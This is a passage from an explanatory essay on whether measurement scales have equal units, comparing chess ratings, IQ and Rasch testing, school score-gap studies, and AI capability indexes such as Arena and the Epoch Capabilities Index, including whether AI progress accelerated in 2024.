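Many forecasters would say that this is too demanding. Straight trends have often continued even when nobody could explain them, and people who predicted a bend have often been wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives examples, including one from early 2026, when a team from Wharton fitted curves to the length of task that AI models can complete and predicted that growth would level off. The next model released was well above their curve. Every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but that doesn't mean it will flatten soon.

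These cases are evidence against expecting trends to bend soon, but weaker evidence about which scale to use. In the example above, the rating line and the strength line were only 11 points apart after one year, which is under two percentage points of expected score. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short period, so a straight-line forecast for next year will succeed on many scales. One scale is better for forecasting only if straight lines on it predict more accurately than straight lines on the others over a long period. Without evidence of that, extending a straight line is a good way to forecast the near future but is little help in predicting the next ten years.

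The trends cited as successes are also a biased sample. People publish charts on which the data look straight, often after trying several axes, and they soon stop citing trends that bend. In a fair test, the forecaster would choose the scale and state the forecast before seeing the outcome.

Felten's chart comes close to such a test because he published it in 2018 on a scale that already existed. The line had been nearly straight for more than thirty years, and Stockfish's slower recent gains suggest that it has bent. Felten had expected this because perfect play sets a limit.

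Trends in AI are much shorter. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr takes the straight line seriously as a starting point but notes that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably tell a break in the trend from noise. The measured tasks may also cover a shrinking share of what people want AI to do, in which case the line could stay straight while broader ability grows more slowly. The line for task length has changed slope, and *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* discusses why.

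Even if a trend stays perfectly straight, extending it predicts only future values on the same scale. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers can project perplexity forward, but they can't say in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill.

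The connection is easier to estimate once a model can do part of the task. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems can already do with minimal competence, and poor for tasks they can't do at all. If every model so far has scored zero, the scores are flat on every scale and there is no trend to extrapolate.

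## What did intelligence and school testing learn about equal units?

Psychologists were arguing about equal units in test scores long before anyone charted AI progress. Equal units matter more in practice here than in chess, because researchers subtract one test score from another to measure how much children have learned, and some school systems use these differences to judge teachers. The subtraction makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of learning everywhere on the scale.

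### How IQ gets its units

In the classical method, an IQ starts as a count of right answers. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people of the same age, ranks them by their number of right answers, and fits the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above average and gets an IQ of 115.

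The step from an IQ of 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the test's publisher chose to fit the scores to a normal curve. Test-takers' answers determine only their ranks, and other curves would fit those ranks just as well.

| Share of people outscored | IQ | Percentile scale | Scale that doubles with each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 84% | 115 | 84 | 200 |
| 97.7% | 130 | 97.7 | 400 |
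| 99.87% | 145 | 99.87 | 800 |

The last step is about a sixteenth as large as the first on the percentile scale, but four times as large as the first on the doubling scale.

One argument for the bell curve is that if intelligence is the sum of many small influences, including a great many genes, it should follow a normal distribution, much as Elo supposed that chess performances do. But if the influences multiply, so that one weak component reduces the effect of the rest, then the logarithm of intelligence should follow the bell curve, which favors the last column. IQ scores can't settle this, because publishers give them a bell shape either way. Raw counts don't help much, since their distribution depends on how many easy and hard questions the test contains. Stevens seems to have had doubts too. In his table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, he listed standard scores, which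 include IQ, under interval scales but put a question mark after them.

An IQ score also compares people only with others their own age. An average child scores 100 at six and again at twelve, despite having learned a great deal in between. To measure growth, we need a scale that covers both ages.

### Questions as opponents

Item response theory tries to build such a scale from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives every person an ability and every question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer is

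P = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is Elo's formula with a question in place of the opponent. The only difference is the unit, which equals about 174 Elo points. A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a pupil one unit higher has a 73% chance.

Under this model, a test developer can compare two questions without knowing how able the pupils are, because ability cancels out. Suppose a weak pupil has odds of 2:1 of answering one question correctly and 1:1 on a harder one. The chance of getting only the easier question right is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, which is twice the chance of getting only the harder one right, 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. For a strong pupil with odds of 8:1 and 4:1, the chances are 8/45 and 4/45, so the ratio is again 2. Similarly, the developer can compare two pupils without the result depending on which questions they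 answered. Rasch called this "specific objectivity".

It fails when some questions separate pupils more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each question a slope, or discrimination, as well as a difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

For example, one question might have a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and another might have a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5.

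| Pupil's ability | Gentle question | Steep question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

An extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by 1.65 on the gentle question and by 7.4 on the steep one, so a unit no longer has a fixed effect on the odds. Neither question is harder for everyone, because weak pupils do worse on the steep one and strong pupils do worse on the gentle one. Two pupils with the same number of right answers can also get different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got right. On multiple-choice tests, a pupil who guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time however hard the question is, so many test developers use a third number to account for guessing.

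Most real tests contain questions with different slopes, so the developer must either drop the questions that don't fit the Rasch model or give up the model's simple unit. Epoch AI chose a model that allows different slopes for its index of AI capability.

### Do Rasch scales have true intervals?

*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) claimed that when the Rasch model holds, it puts people and questions on an interval scale with a common unit. The paper argued that ability and difficulty combine by addition once the chances of success are converted to log-odds, which is the structure Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement requires.

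They tried this on two sets of data. One came from an intelligence test that 1,094 Danish military recruits took. The other described 490 released prisoners by nine yes-or-no facts that the United States parole board used, such as whether they had finished school or had ever used opiates. In the parole data, "ability" meant the ability to complete parole without a violation.

Perline and his colleagues looked for violations of a rule called double cancellation. For any three groups of people and any three questions, if two particular comparisons between the groups' scores come out one way, a third must come out a certain way for the data to be additive. The parole data violated this rule in 24% of the testable cases, and the recruits' intelligence test data in 11%. In an earlier study of how loud sounds seem to listeners, the rate was between 0.2% and 2.6%. The intelligence test fitted the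 model better than the parole data, but still violated the rule at least four times as often as the loudness data. Chance explains some of the failures, because a few of the recruit groups had fewer than twenty members.

The researchers also ran a second program that did not assume the logistic curve. It searched for the order-preserving relabelling that made the percentages most nearly additive. Its ability estimates correlated with the Rasch estimates at 0.990 for the recruits and 0.997 for the prisoners. The agreement was just as close for the parole data, where additivity clearly failed, so it is not strong support for the Rasch scale. Both programs search for the best additive scale, and their estimates can match even when no additive scale fits well.

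### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell argues in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, assume that abilities are quantities and never seriously test the assumption. Abilities might instead have only an order, so that one person could be better at reasoning than another without there being any fact about how much better. Michell looked at how six textbooks explained a model's failure to fit the data. The explanations were uneven slopes or a test that measured several abilities at once, and no textbook mentioned the possibility that the ability might not be a quantity.

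A good fit doesn't rule out his alternative. Michell once wrote a set of attitude statements whose meanings gave them an order but no distances between them, and people's responses still fitted a standard scaling model almost perfectly. Test developers also discard questions that fit badly, which makes a good fit less informative.

His most striking argument concerns a test on which everyone whose ability reaches a question's difficulty gets it right and everyone else gets it wrong. If a pupil gets the three easiest questions right and the other two wrong, their ability must lie between the difficulties of the third and fourth questions. Difficulties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fit this result, and so do 1, 2, 3, 400 and 900. Even though the test makes no mistakes, we can't use its results to work out how far apart the difficulties are.

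In the Rasch model, the distances come from pupils' inconsistency. A pupil who gets 73% of questions of a given difficulty right is one unit above that difficulty only because we have assumed that random variation has a particular shape. Michell writes that psychometricians "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least". Chess ratings depend on inconsistency in the same way. If the higher-rated player always won, game records would give only a ranking.

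It seems odd that removing error should turn a measurement into a mere ranking, and Michell still argued ten years later, in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014), that this is a real problem. But removing error can also hide distances that exist. If two chess players play a match of 10,000 games and we record only who won the match, the better player will nearly always win, even with a lead of 20 rating points. The match result gives only their order, but we can still estimate the gap from the individual games. Losing the distances therefore doesn't prove that there were none. Michell's argument still shows that whether the steps are equal depends on how random variation behaves at different levels, which few people have checked.

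### The replies

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answered that researchers do test these models and often reject them. Each model assumes that ability is a quantity, that a single ability explains the answers, and that the curve has a particular shape, so if the model fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong. They regard this as normal, since scientists can't test any hypothesis entirely on its own. Michell replied that researchers can still test one assumption by treating the others as settled, and that psychometricians never do this for the assumption that ability is a quantity.

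Borsboom and Mellenbergh also denied that a real quantity must pass Michell's preferred tests, the cancellation conditions. A question might tempt some very intelligent people to look for a more complicated answer than the examiner wants, so that it is harder than another question for them but easier for everyone else. The curves for the two questions then cross and additivity fails, even if intelligence is as much a quantity as length. This is a good objection to defining measurement by additivity, but it also makes the claim that ability is a quantity harder to refute, because supporters can blame the questions for any failure.

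Some of Rasch's followers overstate what is special about his model. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* asserts that it is the only method that can turn ordinal data into an interval scale in accordance with conjoint measurement, but Perline and colleagues note that a model with a normal curve and equal slopes is additive too. The Rasch model is distinctive because a person's number of right answers contains everything needed to estimate their ability under the model.

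Another defence is that the scales work. In *Testing & Measurement* (2010), an online discussion among specialists, Borsboom described a mathematics program for children that uses an Elo-like model to choose questions each child has a 70% chance of answering correctly. If a parent wanted 80%, the staff could change the setting on the spot, which in the Rasch model means choosing questions about half a unit easier. Borsboom found it hard to see how the program could be so accurate if differences in ability were "merely ordered". Guenter Trendler, a sceptic of psychological measurement, had said earlier that successful prediction doesn't require measurement. He answered Borsboom by suggesting that someone test some of the axioms of measurement, the conditions a quantity has to meet.

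The program's success is good evidence that a single curve relates children to questions. But like game records, it gives no reason to prefer the abilities to their exponentials, or the reverse. In the same discussion, Andrew Kyngdon made the general point that the psychometrician Frederic Lord had shown that any increasing relabelling of the abilities fits the answers equally well, provided the curves are relabelled to match. Kyngdon added that when the Rasch model and the three-parameter model both fit the same answers, their ability estimates are sure to agree only on the order of the people.

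In practice, test makers are often less strict than this. Derek Briggs, another participant, quoted the technical report of an American state's test, which treated a fit statistic of up to 1.5 as acceptable. The ideal is 1.0, and Briggs said that with more than 500 pupils, even 1.1 would usually be a strong sign that the model doesn't fit.

### Did the reading gap grow?

The choice of scale matters little if reasonable scales lead to the same conclusions. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had found that Black children in the United States started school only modestly behind white children in reading and then fell further behind. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) asked whether the gap would still grow if the scale changed.

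They first show that the same test answers can imply a constant, shrinking or growing gap between groups, depending on how much each skill counts. Suppose a test records whether children have mastered none, one, two or three skills, each of which builds on the one before. One Black child has mastered none and another has mastered two, while one white child has mastered one and another has mastered two. A year later, every child has learned one more skill. If each skill counts equally, the gap between the groups' averages hasn't changed. If the second skill adds almost nothing, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If the second skill is the only one that matters much, the gap grows from zero to 1.15.

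Bond and Lang then looked for ways to rescale the scores from two large American surveys, without changing their order, that made the gap grow as little or as much as possible between kindergarten and third grade, when children are about nine. They also looked for the scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. The gaps below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that white children scored higher.

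| Survey and scale | Kindergarten | Third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Childhood Longitudinal Study: original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| Best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.26 |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth: original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
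| Best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

In the second survey, the scale determines whether the change is an increase or a decrease. The extreme scales are not very natural, since the researchers picked them for their results, and some treat nearly all children as equal apart from a few large jumps. Bond and Lang reply that learning to read may well involve jumps. On the second survey's test, children had to recognise enough words before they could attempt the comprehension questions. The scales chosen for prediction are harder to dismiss, and they also show less growth than the original scales, or none.

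Some of the findings held on all four scales. When the researchers adjusted the first survey's results for family circumstances such as income, education and the number of children's books at home, the kindergarten gap was close to zero on every scale, slightly in favour of Black children. By third grade, white children were ahead on every scale, by 0.17 standard deviations on one and about 0.3 on the other three.

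### Linking grades and judging teachers

It is also hard to compare a five-year-old with a nine-year-old, because they can't usefully take the same test. The Early Childhood study gave each child a short test, used the result to choose an easier or harder second test, and then estimated how many questions the child would have got right on the whole set. Other tests repeat some questions in neighbouring grades and use them to link the grades' scales in a chain, as chess raters link players from different decades.

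A chain like this doesn't settle whether children's abilities spread apart as they grow older. Suppose a weaker pupil rises from 1 to 3 on a Rasch scale while a stronger one rises from 3 to 4.5. The gap between them shrinks from 2 units to 1.5. If we exponentiate the abilities, the gap instead grows fourfold, from about 17 to about 70. Testing specialists have found that some methods of linking tests make pupils' scores bunch together in later grades, while others make them spread out.

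Many researchers avoid the question by rescaling each year's scores to a standard deviation of one, but this can itself create trends. If a nursery programme gives children a 5-point lead when the standard deviation is 10, they are half a standard deviation ahead. If the lead is still 5 points three years later but the standard deviation has grown to 20, the benefit seems to have halved. According to Bond and Lang, the economists Elizabeth Cascio and Douglas Staiger found that this effect explains a modest part of why the benefits of good teaching seem to fade. Bond and Lang doubt that even this estimate would hold on other scales, because it relies on correlations between scores, which also depend on the scale.

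The choice of scale can also affect a teacher's career. Value-added measures rate teachers by how much their pupils' scores improve. Suppose one teacher's class goes from 50% of answers right to 65%, and another's from 85% to 95%. The first teacher's gain is larger in percentage points, 15 against 10. On an Elo-style scale, the gains are about 108 and 210 points, so the second teacher's is nearly twice as large. Lang had earlier published an example where the ranking of teachers was highly sensitive to the scale. Comparing teachers whose pupils start at similar levels removes only part of the problem, because one teacher may help every pupil a little while another helps a few pupils a lot, and the scale determines which average gain is larger.

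### Tying scores to adult lives

If test scores have no units of their own, they might get them from something outside the test. The economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman proposed tying scores to adult outcomes, such as earnings. This resembles how thermometer readings got their units.

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, converted test scores into years of education. They replaced each score in each grade with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. If children who scored 11 went on to complete an average of 10.6 years, a score of 11 became 10.6. A difference between two converted scores is a difference in expected years of schooling, and a year is the same length anywhere on the scale.

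Measured this way, the gap in word reading still seemed to grow, from 0.20 years of education in kindergarten to 0.54 in seventh grade. But the early tests were noisy, and noise shrinks differences in predicted schooling. If half the variation in a test's scores is luck, children who score 10 points above average are typically only 5 points above average in ability, and the predictions reflect the smaller difference. That gives the best prediction for one child, but luck averages out across a large group, so the predictions understate the gap between group averages. Bond and Lang used children's scores on earlier tests to estimate and correct for this shrinkage. The corrected reading gap was practically unchanged, at 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade. The corrected mathematics gap fell from 1.24 to 0.89 years, but that fall could easily be due to chance.

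This approach has considerable drawbacks. The researchers had to wait until the children grew up, and they knew the final schooling of only about half of them, mostly the children of younger mothers. The corrections were also large and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the mathematics gap in kindergarten ran from 0.65 to 2.07 years, and the interval for reading comprehension ran from −3 to more than 7 years.

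Researchers also have to choose an outcome and a scale for it. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year and going from $40,000 to $80,000 are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, but in dollars the second is twice as large. Bond and Lang point out that choosing between wages and their logarithm is essentially a judgment about welfare. Test scores involve the same choice between a scale and its exponential, but with money people at least have reasons to prefer one or the other.

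Anchored scores also measure more than what a child can do now. If children with low scores in kindergarten tend to go on to worse schools, their kindergarten scores already include the effect of those schools. A constant gap therefore shows only that, on average, Black and white children went on to do as well as their early scores predicted, and later schooling could still matter.

Bond and Lang's scale can't show when all children learn more, which is its most serious limitation for claims about growth. They converted the scores separately in each grade, so the average child has the same predicted years of education in kindergarten as in seventh grade. The scale can still show one group of children catching up with another.

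## Where do the units of AI capability indexes come from?

An index of AI ability has to show a whole group improving at once, which Bond and Lang's scale couldn't do. People want to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, although the two have few tests in common. AI benchmarks, the equivalent of school exams, often stop being useful within a year or two because the best models get nearly every question right. Two well-known indexes deal with this differently. Arena's public leaderboard relies on people's votes, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale.

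### What does a 100-point lead on Arena mean?

A visitor to Arena types a question, and two unnamed AI models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, then learns the models' names. Arena treats each vote as a game and fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. It doesn't need Elo's game-by-game updates because a released model's ability, unlike a chess player's, normally doesn't change.

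If one model has a 100-point lead over another, voters should prefer its answer about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a vote for each. The lead predicts how often these voters will prefer the model's answers to the questions they ask, but it doesn't measure how much better those answers are. A vote counts the same whether the voter slightly prefers an answer's tone or the answer has saved them a week of work.

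The lead also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose two models answer four questions in five equally well, so that voters choose at random, and the better model always wins on the fifth. It gets 60% of the votes, a lead of 70 points. If visitors asked harder questions, and the better model won on half of them instead of a fifth, the lead would grow to 191 points without either model changing. Easy questions also limit how large the lead can be. If the weaker model's answers to four questions in five could not be improved, even a perfect model would lead it by only 70 points.

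Voters also reward things other than ability. Arena's staff found in 2024 that longer answers and heavier formatting win votes, and developed a statistical adjustment for both. Individual votes are also hard to predict. On the Arena votes that Tang and colleagues tested, Elo's predictions were about as informative as knowing that one answer in each pair had a 62% or 63% chance of winning.

Arena's ratings therefore have genuine units, but they are units of winning votes.

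### A curve for every benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built its index from scores that already existed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts the number of benchmarks at nearly 40. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its central formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the two-parameter model from school testing, except that a whole benchmark takes the place of a single question.

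On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. If the benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart. A steep slope usually means the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

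Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores they would have if every model had taken every benchmark. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that link their benchmarks.

As in chess, the zero and the unit are conventions. The researchers assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a test of common sense. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Those models are 0.84 apart in the paper's original units, so one original unit equals about 24 index points.

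Epoch AI calls the index linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the index's statistical model, both rises multiply the odds of success on any benchmark by the same amount. But a benchmark that separates AI models at 100 from those at 110 is likely to be too easy for one at 140, so no single test can compare the two rises directly. They are equal only if the assumed curve relating capability to success has the right shape across all the benchmarks that connect the two ranges.

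### Does the choice of curve matter?

Ho and colleagues assumed that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except near 0% and 100%, where it flattens. They chose the logistic curve because it is a smooth version of that shape, not because of how odds combine. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

The two versions fitted almost equally well. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line 86.8%, and both were typically off by about 10 percentage points. But some improvements are larger on one curve than on the other. The next table shows this for a single benchmark, with the step from 27% to 50% counted as one unit on each curve.

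| Improvement | Logistic curve | Clipped straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The last ten percentage points count for more than four times as much on the logistic curve. The difference is smaller in the full index, because a model that scores 98% on one benchmark has usually also taken harder ones, and its scores on those affect its position more. Lewis agrees that the choice between common curves is a fairly minor problem. He found that models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index.

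Lewis worries more about the assumption that the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape and differ only in slope and difficulty. Without this assumption, Lord's point about school tests applies, and the scores determine only the order of the models.

Tasks with different numbers of steps should produce differently shaped curves. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model's chance of getting each one right follows the logistic curve exactly. One more unit of ability then multiplies the model's odds of completing the whole task by up to 148 when it nearly always fails, but by only about 2.7 when it nearly always succeeds. A benchmark of one-step questions and a benchmark of five-step tasks therefore can't both follow the logistic curve, even if they test the same skill.

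### Was GPT-5 a bigger jump than GPT-4?

Ho and colleagues found a larger jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the later one. They put a version of GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the jumps were 0.61 and 0.99. They write that the later jump may be twice as large, but these estimates make it about 1.6 times as large.

One suggested explanation for the mismatch between the index and people's impressions is that OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users saw the improvement gradually. If that is right, the index may be correct and people's impressions wrong. The other is that the estimates for early models are unreliable because few benchmark scores from before 2023 exist, in which case the index may be wrong.

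A third possibility is that people's impressions follow a different scale. Taking the exponential of every capability makes the second jump 3.7 times as large as the first, and a scale that compresses the upper end could make it smaller. Time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is another measure of AI ability, and it doesn't strongly support either ranking. In figures that Epoch AI collected, it grew about 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the estimate for GPT-3 is too rough to establish which factor is larger. When two reasonable measures disagree about which of two gaps is bigger, we shouldn't rely much on a ratio like 1.6.

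### The bend in April 2024

The highest capability score at any given date had risen by about 0.55 units a year since 2023. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, the best fit placed the bend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They had built this method to detect accelerations in future data. On artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so this result alone is weak evidence that progress sped up.

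A later Epoch AI analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 put the bend on 8 April 2024, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. The analysts then resampled the data at random 2,000 times to see how much the answer varied. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily they penalised its extra parameters. The speed-up was most likely between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, and the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

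The acceleration is therefore fairly well supported on this scale, but its size and date are less certain. The whole analysis depends on only 17 models, the ones that set a new record during the four years. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve in that analysis. The comparison matters because a gradual acceleration, unlike a sudden one, can disappear when the scale changes.

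### Could the benchmarks have caused the bend?

Lewis proposes that the tests, as well as the models, changed in 2024. Benchmark developers target tasks that current models can partly do, since a test that all models pass or all models fail is of little use. In 2024 they produced many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. Around the same time, AI companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

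According to Lewis, benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier ones. Suppose that ability rises by one unit every year. A score of 50% would rise to 73% after a year on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 88% on one with a slope of 2. Anyone who assumed that both benchmarks had the same slope would conclude that progress had doubled.

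The index avoids that crude mistake by estimating each slope from models tested on several benchmarks. But few models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, and the estimate depends on the curves having the same shape. The fitting method also penalizes extreme estimates. Lewis found that without this penalty, the new benchmarks are about twice as steep as the old ones, instead of 1.5 times. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 but the method estimates 1.5, a rise from 50% to 88% is measured as a gain of 1.33 units when the true gain is 1.

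A change in the subjects that benchmarks cover could also change how fast an index rises. Suppose that models' ability in mathematics and coding rises by 15 points every year, and their ability in everything else by 5. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks increase the weight on mathematics and coding to nine-tenths, the index rises by 14 points a year, although neither ability is improving faster. The weights in Epoch's index depend on which tests happen to exist. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence.

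A defender of the index can reply that reasoning may matter more at high levels of ability, as it does in mathematics, where a doctoral student relies much less on recall than a ten-year-old does. In that case, the tests changed because ability changed, and a good index should show the faster rise. This is reasonable, but it means the size of the acceleration depends on a judgment about which skills count.

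### Epoch's cross-checks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the index with three other measures. For each one, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and tested how well the curves predicted the later data. It also tried several ways of handling release dates, so that a burst of small releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

| Measure | Did progress speed up? | What the check could rule out |
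|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes | Faults peculiar to Epoch's collection of benchmarks |
| Mathematics index | Yes | A shift from other subjects towards mathematics |
| WeirdML V2 | No | A changing mix of benchmarks |

Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions on the ECI and the two other measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the researchers couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

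The time horizon comes from a different organisation, METR, and uses different tasks, so agreement between it and the index is useful evidence. That evidence is weaker if both scales have the same fault, and Lewis argues that METR's longer tasks separate models more sharply than its short ones. The mathematics index covers a single subject, and the researchers estimated a separate slope for every question, but most of its tests are also recent. Lewis notes that only one of its main benchmarks dates from before 2024, and that this benchmark's slope is 30–40% lower than those of the later ones.

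WeirdML V2 is the most interesting of the three because it is a single benchmark. It gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. The researchers detected no acceleration on it, which is what we would expect if the acceleration elsewhere came only from the changing mix of tests. But they offer another explanation, that AI companies hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions. They also had only about a year of WeirdML scores for models from before the reasoning era, so they could easily have missed a change of pace.

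Ho and colleagues had also left out random selections of benchmarks 100 times, and the average rate of progress stayed close to 0.55 units a year. This shows that no single benchmark drives the trend, but the remaining benchmarks always included both older, gentler tests and newer, sharper ones. The team also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks that companies ignore. Models did better on the published group by about two or three months' worth of progress, which could be chance. This eases the worry that companies train for particular tests, but Lewis's objection would hold even if none did.

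Models without reasoning also seem to have started improving faster. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, scores 126.5. GPT-4.5, released after another year, scores 137.6. The best models without reasoning therefore gained almost nothing in one year and 11 points in the next, and the rise began before o1-preview existed. The scores of the first two models are uncertain by several points, so the contrast may be exaggerated. If it is real, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. Better training methods or a change in the benchmarks might account for the rest.

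Together, the checks make it likely that progress on mathematics and coding tests sped up in 2024. A plausible cause is that companies had begun to train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. The evidence that general ability began to grow twice as fast is much weaker. A better test would give models from every year the same large set of questions, ranging from very easy to very hard and not chosen to suit any of the models. Old benchmarks wouldn't work for this because recent models get nearly everything right.

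### Counting wins instead of scores

One way to avoid the problem of differently shaped curves is to use only the order of the scores on each benchmark. Lewis points out that an Elo-style rating can be computed from any comparison between two competitors, including which of them scored higher on a test. Each benchmark then counts as a game between each pair of models that took it. If model A beats model B on eight benchmarks out of ten, its odds are 4:1 and its lead is about 240 Elo points. Stretching or squeezing a benchmark's scores doesn't change the ratings, provided the scores stay in the same order.

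But the size of a lead now depends on how often the models' order changes from one benchmark to another. If A beats B by one percentage point on all ten benchmarks, their ratings are infinitely far apart. If A is 50 percentage points ahead on eight and slightly behind on the other two, its lead is 240 rating points. This is Michell's paradox from school testing again, because a perfectly consistent order leaves no way to measure distance. Counting wins also leaves the ratings dependent on the choice of benchmarks. Adding ten coding tests would favour models that are good at coding, as it does in Epoch's index.

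AGI-Elo, a system that Shuo Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025, has models play against test cases instead of each other. When a model solves a case, the model's rating rises and the case's rating falls. When it fails, the reverse happens. The system covers images, language and actions such as driving. Because cases have ratings too, it can estimate how far a model is from mastering the hardest ones. For example, a model would need a rating of about 2,800 to have a 99% chance of solving a case rated 2,000.

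This is close to the Rasch model, so it has the same simple unit and also requires every case to separate models equally sharply. Ratings for driving and language share a scale only to the extent that the same models attempt both, and even then 100 points may not represent a comparable improvement in each.

### The index in late 2026

Since the first reasoning models, the best ECI scores have closely followed a straight line. Epoch AI fitted the line to record-setting models up to June 2026 and puts its slope at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

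| Model | Released | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

The line reaches 168 when extended to mid-November 2026, with a 90% range for the next record of about 164 to 174. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores change slightly as new results arrive because Epoch AI refits the whole model each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 161 in the September data.

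We can convert 14 points a year into growth in odds, as Felten did for chess, but unlike in chess, the growth rate depends on the benchmark. In the paper's original units, a year's progress multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by about 3.2 on one with a slope of 2. So taking the exponential of an ECI score doesn't give a strength with a fixed meaning.

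Epoch also calculates separate scores for some subjects. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics benchmarks, a record. In software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a customer who wants a model for programming should prefer Claude Fable 5.1, even though its overall score is two points lower. That two-point gap depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

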